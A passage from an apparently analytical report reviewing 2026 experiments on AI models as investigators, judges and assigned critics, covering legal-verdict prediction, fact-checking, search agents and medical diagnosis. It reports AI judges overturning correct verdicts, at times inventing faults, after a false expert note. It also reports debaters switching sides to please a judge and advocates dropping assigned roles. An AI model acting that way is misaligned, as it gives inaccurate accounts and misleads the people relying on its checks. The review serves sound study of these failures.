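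At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. But 15 random guessers choosing among four options would include the right answer 98.7 per cent of the time, so the result is very little evidence that any method could pick it out.

Several of the hardest questions depended on material the models lacked, such as the text of a 2014 resolution or a 2024 constitutional ruling. An investigator with search tools could look up the resolution, and a Colombian lawyer for the opposing party would probably provide it.

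*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini across 568 forecasting questions, and puts the usual range among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a human challenger would share fewer errors with an AI investigator than another AI model would.

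### Which models the evidence covers

The evidence on shared errors covers models at or near the frontier in 2026 and is consistent with the older results. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude made shared, confident mistakes on graduate-level science questions, though on only 46 questions.

The evidence on debate is much weaker in this respect, because nearly all of it comes from models with 4 to 10 billion parameters. The strongest systems in these debates were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have long since overtaken. A stronger model may be better at recognising a sound argument from a minority, which would raise the gains that Zhao and colleagues measured. It may also follow a majority more readily. When Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated part of their experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, its agents adopted the most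 common answer 95.4 per cent of the time, the highest rate in the study. That test was preliminary and covered only one model, and the study did not include frontier models or models trained to reason at length before answering. Batra and colleagues' comparison of debate with solitary reflection would be easy to repeat with such models, since it needs only their answers and an answer key.

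## Experiments with opposing roles inside one AI system

In the debates among equal agents, every agent tried to find the right answer and none was assigned to object. A designer can assign that role, as the Dutch police did when they introduced reviewers, and let the same system rule on the objections. A critic whose prompt requires it to object should be less likely to start agreeing. But the critic improves the findings only if it keeps to its role and its objections correct more errors than they cause.

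### A defence lawyer for a biased judge

AI systems built to predict court verdicts usually take the facts from written judgments, which tend to follow the prosecution's account. Models that read these descriptions convict too readily. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) adds a defence lawyer to counter this bias, with one language model playing both judge and lawyer under different prompts.

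The OBJECTION system takes three questions in the order that criminal law follows in many civil-law countries: whether the act meets the definition of a crime, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the person can be held responsible. At each stage the model gives a provisional answer as judge. Then, as lawyer, it either writes a defence that must quote the facts or replies "No Objection". It then answers again as judge, accepting only the points that fit the facts. If the answer at any stage favours the defendant, the system acquits and stops.

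In one case, a 76-year-old man lost money at cards in the defendant's home, came back with a knife and stabbed at the defendant. After somebody took the knife away, the defendant knocked the man down and pressed a knee on his neck for about ten minutes until the police arrived, and the man died. As judge, the model first decided that the danger had ended when the man lost the knife. As lawyer, it pointed out that the man had kept struggling and threatening to kill the defendant, who had called the police twice and begged them to hurry. The model then accepted self-defence. These facts were in the case description from the start, so the lawyer role only made the judge role reconsider evidence it already had.

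Jeong and Lee tested the system on 3,412 judgments from South Korean criminal courts, including 2,121 acquittals and 1,291 convictions. They treated the court's verdict as the correct answer. They mainly used Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

| System | Innocent found guilty | Guilty found innocent | Wrong verdicts out of 3,412 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, fine-tuned on artificial innocent cases | 82.9% | 50.1% | 2,406 |
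| Three stages, no lawyer | 84.5% | 10.0% | 1,921 |
| Model reviews its own answer | 86.3% | 2.9% | 1,867 |
| Debate without assigned sides | 43.0% | 5.3% | 980 |
| OBJECTION | 16.7% | 31.3% | 758 |

The main result is that wrong findings of guilt fell to 16.69 per cent, from 82.93 per cent for the best earlier system. That system is a weak baseline, though, because it did worse than random guessing on these cases, convicting 83 per cent of the innocent defendants and only 50 per cent of the guilty ones.

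The debate is a more serious alternative to OBJECTION, which made fewer errors in total partly because 62 per cent of the cases were acquittals. If only one defendant in ten were innocent, OBJECTION's error rates would produce about 30 wrong verdicts in every 100 cases and the debate's about 9. Jeong and Lee defend accepting more false acquittals to avoid false convictions because a false conviction is irreversible, while a false acquittal can be corrected. A criminal court might accept that reasoning, but an investigator of warehouse fires has no obvious reason to.

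### Better judgment or a shifted threshold

A judge can convict fewer innocent people without judging any better, by demanding more proof. Jeong and Lee's results show how hard it is to tell whether adding a lawyer improves a system's judgment or only makes it demand more proof. They used CAIL, a Chinese collection of cases, some of which earlier researchers had rewritten to make the defendants innocent. The three-stage system without a lawyer convicted 53.21 per cent of the innocent and missed 3.93 per cent of the guilty. Adding the lawyer cut wrong convictions to 10.71 per cent but raised missed guilty cases to 33.93 per cent. For every 100 innocent and 100 guilty defendants, the lawyer prevented about 42 wrong convictions and 30 correct ones, and total errors fell from 57 to 45.

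A simple model suggests that the fall in total errors does not reflect better judgment. In this model, the judge gives every case a score for guilt and convicts above some threshold. The scores of guilty and innocent defendants form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The judge's ability to tell the groups apart depends on the separation, which is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but leaves the separation unchanged.

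The error rates imply a separation of 1.68 without the lawyer and 1.66 with the lawyer. Under this model, raising the threshold until the judge convicted 10.71 per cent of the innocent would have made it miss 33.1 per cent of the guilty, almost exactly the miss rate with the lawyer. Total errors fell only because the original judge leaned so heavily towards convicting. On this comparison, a stricter standard of proof could have done everything the lawyer did, assuming a designer could get the model to apply one.

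Jeong and Lee also tested the finished system with parts removed, a procedure called ablation, on CAIL and a second collection of the same type, ELAM. They removed the lawyer in one version and, in another, replaced it with a generic critic, which checks whether the reasoning is sound and has no side to defend.

| Cases | Version | Innocent found guilty | Guilty found innocent | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
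| CAIL | With lawyer | 10.7% | 33.9% | 1.66 |
| CAIL | Lawyer removed | 27.9% | 37.1% | 0.92 |
| CAIL | Generic critic instead | 55.7% | 5.7% | 1.44 |
| ELAM | With lawyer | 23.2% | 21.6% | 1.52 |
| ELAM | Lawyer removed | 38.8% | 2.0% | 2.34 |
| ELAM | Generic critic instead | 56.4% | 2.0% | 1.89 |

On CAIL, removing the lawyer made both kinds of error more common. A change of threshold can't do that, so the lawyer did improve the judgment there. The size of the improvement depends on the baseline, because the two systems without a lawyer differ a great deal from each other. On ELAM, removing the lawyer raised wrong convictions by 16 points but nearly eliminated missed guilty cases, and total errors fell. There the lawyer moved the threshold and made the judge somewhat less accurate overall. Jeong and Lee draw a similar conclusion from the ELAM result, calling the lawyer a counterweight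 rather than a reasoning enhancer.

The lawyer had its best result on the Korean cases. Without it, the three-stage system convicted 84 per cent of the innocent and 90 per cent of the guilty, so it barely distinguished between them (a separation of 0.27). With the lawyer, the separation was 1.45. But the debate without assigned sides reached 1.79, so the gain did not depend on having a lawyer.

The three-stage system convicted about as many innocent people with the generic critic as with no critic. The model mostly approved its own reasoning when asked whether it was sound, but when asked to find a reasonable doubt, it found one in guilty cases as well as innocent ones. When Jeong and Lee added the lawyer to the earlier fine-tuned system, which had already learned to look for signs of innocence, the combination acquitted 99 per cent of the guilty on both CAIL and ELAM. An assigned critic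 that pushes in one direction helps only when the judge leans the other way, so a designer has to know which way the judge leans. With a softer version of the lawyer, the system convicted 31.07 per cent of the innocent on CAIL, and its published scores imply that it missed only about 7 per cent of the guilty, which is fewer errors in total than with the full-strength lawyer.

Some of the lawyer's apparent victories came from the model contradicting itself. In the Korean cases, the system acquitted 404 guilty defendants, 370 of them at the first stage. In roughly 68 per cent of those 370 cases, the model's written reasoning concluded that the act met the definition of a crime, but the model then gave the opposite verdict. Software could catch such contradictions, but they may also have produced some of the correct acquittals, so fixing them could increase wrong convictions.

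The effect also varied with the model. On the Korean cases, the lawyer cut wrong convictions by 60 points with Gemma-2-9B but raised them by 10 with Llama-3.1-8B, which already acquitted many defendants. Among larger commercial models, wrong convictions fell from 76.75 to 61.95 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash but only from 59.71 to 58.46 per cent with GPT-4.1 mini. All of these models are old as of late 2026, and nobody has shown how much bias toward guilty verdicts a lawyer would need to correct in current ones.

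### Advocate, challenger and auditor

Opposing roles can also propose evidence while something else makes the decision. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, published in November 2026, tests such a system, called a Tribunal, on 300 public claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. For each claim, every arrangement read the same fixed packet of evidence, usually eight passages, some of which belonged to other claims. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, not enough information and conflicting evidence.

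In the Tribunal, an advocate and a challenger read the packet separately and propose findings with quotations. Software checks that the quotations appear in the packet. An auditor then reads each quotation without knowing who proposed it or whether it was meant to support or refute the claim. A finding counts only if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's. A fixed rule turns the surviving findings into a verdict, called a certificate. If no findings survive, the Tribunal abstains.

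The comparison included a single judge, a majority vote by the same judge after reading the passages in five different orders, the Tribunal alone, and a combination that uses the judge's verdict unless a certificate replaces it. All the rows below use Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters.

| Arrangement | Right out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 186 | 3,754 |
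| Vote of five | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 |
| Judge corrected by the Tribunal | 195 | about 21,000 |

With other models in its roles, the Tribunal alone was right on 153 to 164 claims. Its certificates were about as reliable (78 per cent) as the judge's decided verdicts (75 per cent). It fell behind the judge by abstaining on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge had got right. Some abstentions came from clumsy rules. For the claim that tourism makes up 24 per cent of Kenya's GDP, the packet held three figures between 8 and 11 per cent, and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. The software still blocked the finding because the claim didn't state a year.

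As a corrector, the Tribunal changed 16 of the judge's wrong verdicts to right ones, or 14 per cent of the judge's errors, and 7 right verdicts to wrong ones, or 3.8 per cent of the judge's correct verdicts. By the earlier arithmetic of repairs and damages, a corrector with those rates stops helping once the judge is right more than about 79 per cent of the time. This judge was right 62 per cent of the time, so the Tribunal helped overall. Before the experiment, the researchers had set a limit of two overturned verdicts for every hundred correct ones. All six versions of the Tribunal exceeded it, overturning between 3.8 and 5.1.

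The three-point gain from correction was no bigger than the gain from the vote, which used no roles and slightly fewer tokens. Both gains are small compared with the 8 per cent of claims on which the vote and the single judge differed in correctness only because the passages came in a different order. The Tribunal also provides a list of quotations that a person can check. Even that needs caution, because in an earlier trial by the same researchers, two of the three verdicts that the Tribunal corrected rested on unsound reasoning.

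### The auditor decides

Changing the models that played the advocate and challenger had little effect on the results. Two versions of the Tribunal with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85 to 95 per cent of claims, compared with 72 to 75 per cent for two versions with the same advocate and challenger but auditors of different sizes. One version used Nemotron, by far the weakest judge in the study, as the challenger, with no visible harm. The advocate and challenger can only put quotations forward, and the outcome then depends on how the auditor reads them, so in practice the Tribunal is a second judge that reads one quotation at a time.

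That makes the auditor's independence important, and the researchers tried to increase it by using an auditor from another family of models. With Qwen 27B in every role, 24 of the 52 certificates issued on claims that the 27B judge had got wrong were also wrong. With Google's Gemma 4 31B as auditor, 32 of 59 such certificates were wrong. This is a higher share, not the lower one they wanted, though the difference is within the range of chance.

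This may be because two judges of similar size from different companies shared more errors than two sizes of one company's model. The study measures shared errors on a scale where zero means that two checkers go wrong together only as often as expected from their accuracy, and one means that they are wrong on exactly the same claims. The Gemma judge and the 27B Qwen judge scored 0.78, while the 9B and 27B Qwen judges scored 0.52.

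Much of that similarity came from a shared tendency not to decide. One claim named two men who had received eight-month sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque. The relevant passage described the attack and the sentences but named no one. The 9B judge accepted the claim as supported, while the 27B and Gemma judges answered that there was not enough information. The 27B judge gave that answer on 151 of the 300 claims and judged only 156 of the 300 correctly, 30 fewer than the 9B judge. The prompts had been developed with the 9B model, which may have favoured it.

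The Tribunal helped most when it combined a reluctant model with a decisive one. A Tribunal with 27B proposers and a 9B auditor raised the 27B judge from 156 to 186 correct verdicts, fixing 37 wrong verdicts and making 7 correct ones wrong. But the 9B judge alone also got 186 correct, in 46 seconds per claim.

The researchers also withheld the real evidence, leaving only passages written for other claims. The right response was usually to abstain, but the 9B judge still reached a verdict on 43 claims and the 9B Tribunal on 38. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage from an unrelated story mentioned a prank website called React 365. The advocate and the challenger both quoted it as refuting the claim, the auditor agreed, and the system issued a certificate. All three roles were built on one model and misread the passage in the same way. Checking the quotation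 could not catch the error because the quotation was genuine.

### Told to disagree

OBJECTION and the Tribunal both give the opposing role a fixed place in a procedure. A simpler method is to tell agents in a discussion to be tougher on one another. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested this by having committees of two or three agents discuss 50 survey questions on political and social issues. The agents were built from GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and a model called Inkling. For each reply, the agent received a friendly instruction to look for common ground, a hostile one to stress-test every position and avoid agreeing without a substantive reason, or neither. Each agent wrote its reply, rated how far it agreed with the other agent's message, and stated its current answer.

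Agents reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 per cent of replies under friendly instructions and in 10 to 19 per cent under hostile ones, depending on the committee. A separate model read the replies without seeing these ratings, and its judgements mostly matched them. But the agents' final answers in a discussion were the same as their first ones in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of comparisons.

Qian then secretly instructed one agent to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering, and the agent disagreed every time. The agents that received these replies reported disagreement in 76.0 per cent of their own replies, up from 25.7 per cent in the ordinary discussions. They changed their answers in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.4 per cent without the forced opposition. One model, Qwen, kept less closely to the exact wording of its earlier position but gave the same answer.

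Survey questions have no correct answer, so an agent that kept its answer was not making a mistake. The agents' stability is still striking compared with the debates among small models, where disagreement usually ended in unanimity. The newer models may hold their positions better, or a model may have less reason to defer on a question about people's political opinions than on a physics problem. A transcript full of objections is poor evidence that the objections had any effect, so it is safer for designers to record each agent's answer before and after every exchange.

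When an agent changed its answer, it had usually just conceded an objection. In one discussion, an agent switched after another pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the first agent had missed. Qian suggests that such gaps are rare among agents with the same prompt and knowledge, and recommends giving them different information or tools instead of different attitudes, but did not test this.

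### Advocates that abandon their side

An assigned critic is useful only if it performs its role. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) tests whether advocates keep to their roles in TRUST, a system that rates political statements using one critical, one balanced and one charitable advocate. The charitable advocate receives a fact-check of the statement and has to look for the statement's legitimate core. A separate model then classifies the stance the advocate took in its text.

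Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the charitable role in only 15 of 150 texts when its prompt said that the fact-check took priority over the role. Dietrich rewrote the prompt to make the advocate search for a valid core even when the facts contradicted the statement. Claude then kept the role in 39 per cent of texts on the 30 English statements, while Mistral Large did so in 67 per cent. When Claude dropped the role, it often became a critic, whereas Mistral more often became neutral.

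Whether the models kept to their assigned roles depended on how factually sound they rated each statement. In the charitable role, Claude was always charitable to statements it rated as factually sound and never to those it rated as selectively distorted. In the critical role, Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked all the statements it rated worst and 78 per cent of those it rated one step better, but none of the 56 it rated as neutral or sound. When asked to criticise the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, which many economists accept, it sometimes defended the claim instead.

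These patterns probably look clearer than they are. The same advocate gave the factual rating and wrote the text, so a text that calls a statement distorted will naturally read as critical. Mistral Large was also the classifier, so it classified its own writing in the comparison with Claude.

An advocate that gives up when the facts are against it has some appeal for an AI investigator, because a critic that attacks only weak findings is closer to authentic dissent than one that always objects. But the advocates in this system took their facts from the fact-check. If the fact-check had misread a source, the charitable advocate would have dropped the statement and the critical one would have attacked it, leaving no role to question the misreading.

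Some models never take up the opposing role. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had AI agents draft a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, a single model from one of six families played all the characters, such as an idealist, a libertarian and a secretary who wrote up the text. Half the sessions included an adversary called the Hegemon.

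In two of the six, Mistral and Elephant, the Hegemon voted for every provision. Its opening proposals were already indistinguishable from those of the cooperative characters, so it had not given in to pressure from the others. The Z-AI model's Hegemon, by contrast, voted against 94 per cent of provisions. Mistral also took the more agreeable option in Dietrich's study, where it stayed loyal to the charitable role, but two experiments with different tasks are weak evidence of a general habit.

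Even where the Hegemon worked, it had no measurable effect on the final constitutions, which covered the same range of themes with and without it. Drafts passed by majority vote, so a lone dissenter could not block them, and no rule required the others to answer its objections. Speaking order had more influence. The software loaded the characters alphabetically, so the same one always spoke first, and it supplied 36 per cent of the clauses whose origin the researchers could trace, compared with about 15 per cent for most of the others.

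### Arguing against a belief

In Nemeth's experiments with people, an appointed critic stimulated less thought than a sincere one using the same script. A language model writes its own script, and it may write a worse one for a side it doesn't favour. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this with GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model 300 moral and other contested questions five times, reworded the questions, and kept the 145 on which every model's answer stayed the same. They treated a stable answer as the model's belief.

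The models then debated one another in pairs, three turns each, arguing both for and against their own beliefs. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner. All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared single arguments by the same model without knowing the model's belief, it preferred those that went against that belief. It rated them clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and more attacks on the opponent.

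Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they admit this may not apply to AI systems as it does to people. The debate judge chose the same side of a question, whichever model argued it, in 78 to 86 per cent of repeated trials, which suggests a simpler explanation. If the judge shared most of the debaters' beliefs, as models often do, then a model arguing for its own belief was usually arguing for the judge's too. The losing side would have needed better arguments and still lost. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the questions have no correct answers and the researchers did not measure the judge's beliefs.

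If the simpler explanation is right, internal challenge has a serious problem. An internal critic has to argue against a conclusion the investigator has already reached, and when one model plays both roles, the critic usually shares that conclusion. The critic may write an excellent objection that the same model, as judge, then rejects because its confidence in the conclusion never fell.

When the models could choose a side and knew that the judge's supposed personality clashed with their belief, they often switched to the side the judge would like. They rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. In debates where one model could read the other's latest argument before replying, the judge favoured the model that spoke second in all but one pairing. The side-switching is a further reason to withhold the investigator's draft conclusion from a critic that is free to choose its position.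 An agent that must attack the draft has to read it, but the designer can ask the agent for its own answer first.

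## Experiments with AI investigators that gather their own evidence

In nearly all the AI experiments so far, the researchers chose the evidence and every agent read the same file. An investigator has to find its own evidence, which adds ways to go wrong. It may never search for the document that contradicts its theory. It may see that document in a list of results and not open it, or read it and keep the theory anyway. A remedy for one of these failures may not fix the others.

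### An agent with the wrong first idea

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured each of these stages separately. They generated 200 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents and a question, such as who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". Three firsthand records from the time supported the right answer, and three later records supported a wrong one. The names were invented, so a model could not answer from memory. An agent could take up to eight actions. With each one, it could either search by keyword, which returned up to three documents with brief snippets, or open a document in full.

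Some agents received only the question. Others also received a hint in which the user named the wrong candidate as the likely answer, said they were unsure, and asked the agent to check. The table shows how many percentage points each measure fell with the wrong hint.

| Model | Right answers | Runs whose searches returned counter-evidence | Runs that opened counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
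| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | No detectable fall | No detectable fall | No detectable fall |

A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, gave too many empty responses for a fair comparison.

The two GPT models went wrong mainly in their searches. Luna's searches returned counter-evidence in 76 per cent of runs without the hint and in 20.5 per cent with it. The hint also raised the share of its queries containing the wrong candidate's name from 14 to 79 per cent. Keyword search favours documents containing the query's words, so Luna mostly found documents about the person the user had named. Xiao and Yu therefore can't tell a preference for supporting evidence from a habit of copying the user's words into the search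 box.

Qwen3-Next usually had the counter-evidence in its results but often didn't open it. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax opened it almost as often as before and still made more mistakes. When MiniMax had opened counter-evidence, it gave the wrong candidate in 45 per cent of runs with the hint and 23 per cent without.

The damage may come more from trusting the user than from holding a theory. A correct hint from the user raised accuracy by up to 30.5 points, but asking agents to state their own hypothesis before searching changed accuracy little for most models. Those agents were guessing about fictional people with no evidence, so the result may not apply to an investigator like the magistrate at Outreau, who had three accusers supporting his theory.

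Another of Xiao and Yu's experiments is closer to an investigation that has already gone in the wrong direction. They gave agents a record of ten search steps that led nowhere, then counted how often the agents switched to a productive line. Without any record, agents always switched. After the dead end, Qwen3-Next switched only 23.5 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent after an equally long record of irrelevant searches. The dead end lowered the switching rate of seven other models by between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, and did not lower MiniMax's.

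In a related test, whether a summary attributed the dead-end work to the agent itself or to a previous assistant made no detectable difference. A designer who replaces a stuck investigator with a new agent should therefore probably withhold the old one's notes, whereas the second magistrate at Outreau inherited his predecessor's file.

Even Opus 5, which the hint did not affect, was sensitive to the order of search results. When limited to three actions, it adopted the wrong candidate 26 percentage points more often if the document supporting that candidate came first. It never adopted the wrong candidate in the 58 runs in which it opened the document supporting the right one, but it did in 43 per cent of the other 142. When Xiao and Yu instead handed over all the relevant evidence in full, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models. This supports having one agent collect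 documents and another read all of them before deciding, but the support is weakened because some models avoided the wrong answer by not choosing. GLM-5 declined to choose in about two thirds of the runs with full evidence.

### Evidence collected and then set aside

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied the last stage, where an investigator has good evidence and must act on it. The investigators were AI judges that checked whether another AI agent had completed a task, such as copying 200 customer records into a database. A judge could read the whole record of the agent's work, query the database, run code and inspect files. Automatic tests determined whether the agent had actually completed the task.

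Four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B) assessed tasks from five collections. Each judge assessed a task three times, and the majority became its verdict. It then did the same with one added sentence, which falsely said that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. This sentence overturned up to 40 per cent of a judge's correct verdicts. An offhand remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work still overturned about 10 per cent.

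In the database case, the judge confirmed that all 200 records were there and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then ruled that the agent had failed, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence". Between 67 and 75 per cent of the Claude judges' harmful reversals followed this pattern. The two open-weight judges more often invented a fault or stopped looking early. Other AI models sorted the reversals into these types, so the shares are approximate.

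The Claude judges reversed correct verdicts slightly more often when they had taken more steps in their investigations. Harder cases probably take more steps too, so this doesn't show that investigating longer does harm.

The note works like a critic who must always object and offers no evidence. In response to it, Sonnet 4.6 reversed 18 per cent of its right verdicts and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. If it started with 80 right verdicts out of 100, it would reverse 14.4 of those and correct 6 wrong ones, leaving 71.6 right. Brown and colleagues tried four remedies, and the best was a single line telling the judge to treat earlier reviews as unreliable and reach its own conclusion. The rates fell to 5 and 12 per cent, which would leave 78.4 right verdicts. The line mostly made the judge less likely to change any verdict, right or wrong. This is a drawback because about a third of the helpful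 reversals came from a real check that the judge had skipped the first time.

The wording of an objection also matters. In a separate test on Sonnet 4.6, a note with instructions to check for certain faults had far less effect on the judge than a note with a claim that the faults were there. An internal red team's verdict may therefore sway an investigator without any supporting argument. Software could pass on only the checks the red team proposes, such as counting the records in the original table, and withhold the red team's conclusion from the investigator.

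### Telling an agent to look for counter-evidence

A forced rival hypotheses rule can be added to a prompt in one line. Xiao and Yu tried two versions on six of their models after a wrong hint. They told the agent either to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering or to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen. The last two columns show how much each instruction changed accuracy, in percentage points.

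| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong hint | Search for evidence against | Read a source for each candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | −1.0 | −2.0 |

For Sol, a one-sentence instruction undid nearly all the damage. The reading rule did less, perhaps because it covers only candidates the agent has already found, and an agent that has searched for one name may know of no other. GLM-5 gained 30 points while opening hardly any more counter-evidence, so the instruction must have changed how it used what it read. MiniMax opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate. Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory. Because the same instruction helped four models and hurt a fifth,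 a designer would have to repeat the tests on the model they plan to use.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how models test a theory when nobody has suggested one. It adapts an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, which they tried to discover by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fitted. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Many people guessed something narrower, such as even numbers, and kept proposing triples that fitted their guess. Only 6 of 29 were right the first time they announced a rule.

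In the version for AI, a model has 45 rounds, and in each it states its current guess and then tests a triple. Jhaveri and colleagues ran eleven set-ups on 80 games each, five with models that answer directly and six with models that reason at length first. The models found the rule in 6 to 73 per cent of games. Every model mostly tested triples that fit its current guess. The ratio of tests that didn't fit the guess to tests that did was between 0.14 and 0.72.

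They then borrowed two remedies from research on people. With "Think in opposites", the model is told to pick a property of the last triple and try one with the opposite property. With "Dual goal", it is told to find two complementary rules, so that a triple that breaks one is an example of the other. Among the six reasoning set-ups, average success rose from 42 per cent to 55 per cent with opposites and 57 per cent with dual goals. The average ratio of tests the models expected to fail to tests they expected to pass rose from 0.30 to 0.46 with opposites and 0.65 with dual goals, which is still only about two for every three. In the set-ups without long reasoning, opposites helped a little and dual goals lowered average success from 19 to 13 per cent.

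A ratio below one is not always a fault, because a triple that fits the guess can refute it if the true rule is narrower. The hidden rules in this experiment were generally broad, though, which made triples that don't fit the guess unusually useful. The ratio also doesn't measure other skills. When the researchers switched on long reasoning in three Qwen models, success rose although the ratio fell. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the least to gain, and its success rate rose from 73 to 78 per cent with either remedy.

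Training can make part of the habit last without the prompt. Qwen models trained on their own games under the opposites prompt did better than before, even when the prompt was removed. They also improved on a different puzzle, working out which objects switch on a machine, though on that puzzle the prompt helped more than the training did.

Every test in both puzzles gives a correct result immediately. An investigator of a warehouse fire may think of the right test, such as checking whether the alarm was working, but find that only the owner knows the answer.

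### A challenger that asks questions

A designer can assign the doubting to a separate role instead of instructing the investigator to doubt itself. Two medical systems do this in different ways. In *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), a critic must find evidence in the patient's case that contradicts the first diagnosis, however strong that diagnosis is. This critic has the same limits as any checker that sees only the shared record. In *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), a challenger reads the first attempt at a diagnosis and names what is missing, such as an alternative disease that nobody considered. The system can then fetch outside evidence to fill that gap.

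In *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, Marozzo and Liò (2026) measured the contribution of a challenger that asks questions. Their system diagnoses faults in machines, plumbing and electrical equipment by interviewing the user. One part conducts the interview and proposes a cause, and another keeps a weighted list of rival causes. A third, the counterfactual investigator, works out what observation would count against the leading cause. If a water pump sometimes fails to start and the leading theory is a blockage, this part asks whether water flows normally once the pump is running.

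The experiment used 100 solved cases from technical forums. An AI playing the user answered questions based on the thread, without seeing the solution, and an AI evaluator scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100 for how close it came to the solution.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 79.2 |
| Without the final comparison of rival diagnoses | 76.0 |
| Without follow-up questions | 75.0 |
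| Without the counterfactual challenge | 74.0 |
| Without the list of rival causes | 72.8 |
| One agent that reasons and asks questions | 72.8 |
| One agent that answers at once | 67.3 |

Removing the challenge lowered the score by 5.2 points, and removing the follow-up questions lowered it by 4.2. The two parts overlap because the challenger helps write the questions, so the scores are consistent with the challenge working largely by obtaining new answers, but they don't prove it. The full system's score has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 72.7 to 83.7, and Marozzo and Liò give no intervals for the reduced versions. One model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also served as investigator, stand-in and evaluator. The full system still beat a single questioning agent by 6.2 points with GPT-5.6 Terra as investigator and by 7.7 with Claude Sonnet 5.

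The system was better at thinking of the right cause than at choosing it. If it had always picked the best cause on its own list, it would have scored 89.2, ten points higher than it did. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since the user may not know the fact needed to identify the right cause. In ten cases, the researchers added a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user, and the system adopted it in two.

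The best-known system of this type comes from Microsoft. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into investigations. Each starts with a few sentences about a patient. The system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, and a separate model with the case file reveals findings only when asked. One language model plays a panel of five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis ranks the likely diseases, Dr. Test-Chooser picks tests, Dr. Stewardship objects to tests that are poor value and Dr. Checklist checks for mistakes. Dr. Challenger acts as devil's advocate by pointing out contrary evidence and proposing tests that could refute the leading diagnosis.

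With OpenAI's o3, a strong model at the time, the panel diagnosed 81.9 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 78.6 per cent for o3 alone, a difference that chance could explain. The panel more clearly reduced the average cost per patient, from $7,850 to $4,735. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel.

These results don't isolate Dr. Challenger's contribution, because none of the five versions that Nori and colleagues compared drops a role. The versions differ in whether the panel may ask questions or order tests, whether it has a budget, and whether several panels work in parallel. The researchers credit Dr. Challenger and Dr. Hypothesis because, in cases they inspected by hand, the panel often looked for contrary evidence where o3 alone held to its first impression. Their detailed example points to Dr. Hypothesis. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand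 sanitiser, and o3 alone pursued a theory about antibiotics, even ordering a brain scan. Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a poison within the hospital in the first round, and the patient admitted drinking sanitiser when the panel asked, so a good list of rival diagnoses and one inexpensive question were enough to solve the case.

### New evidence or more argument

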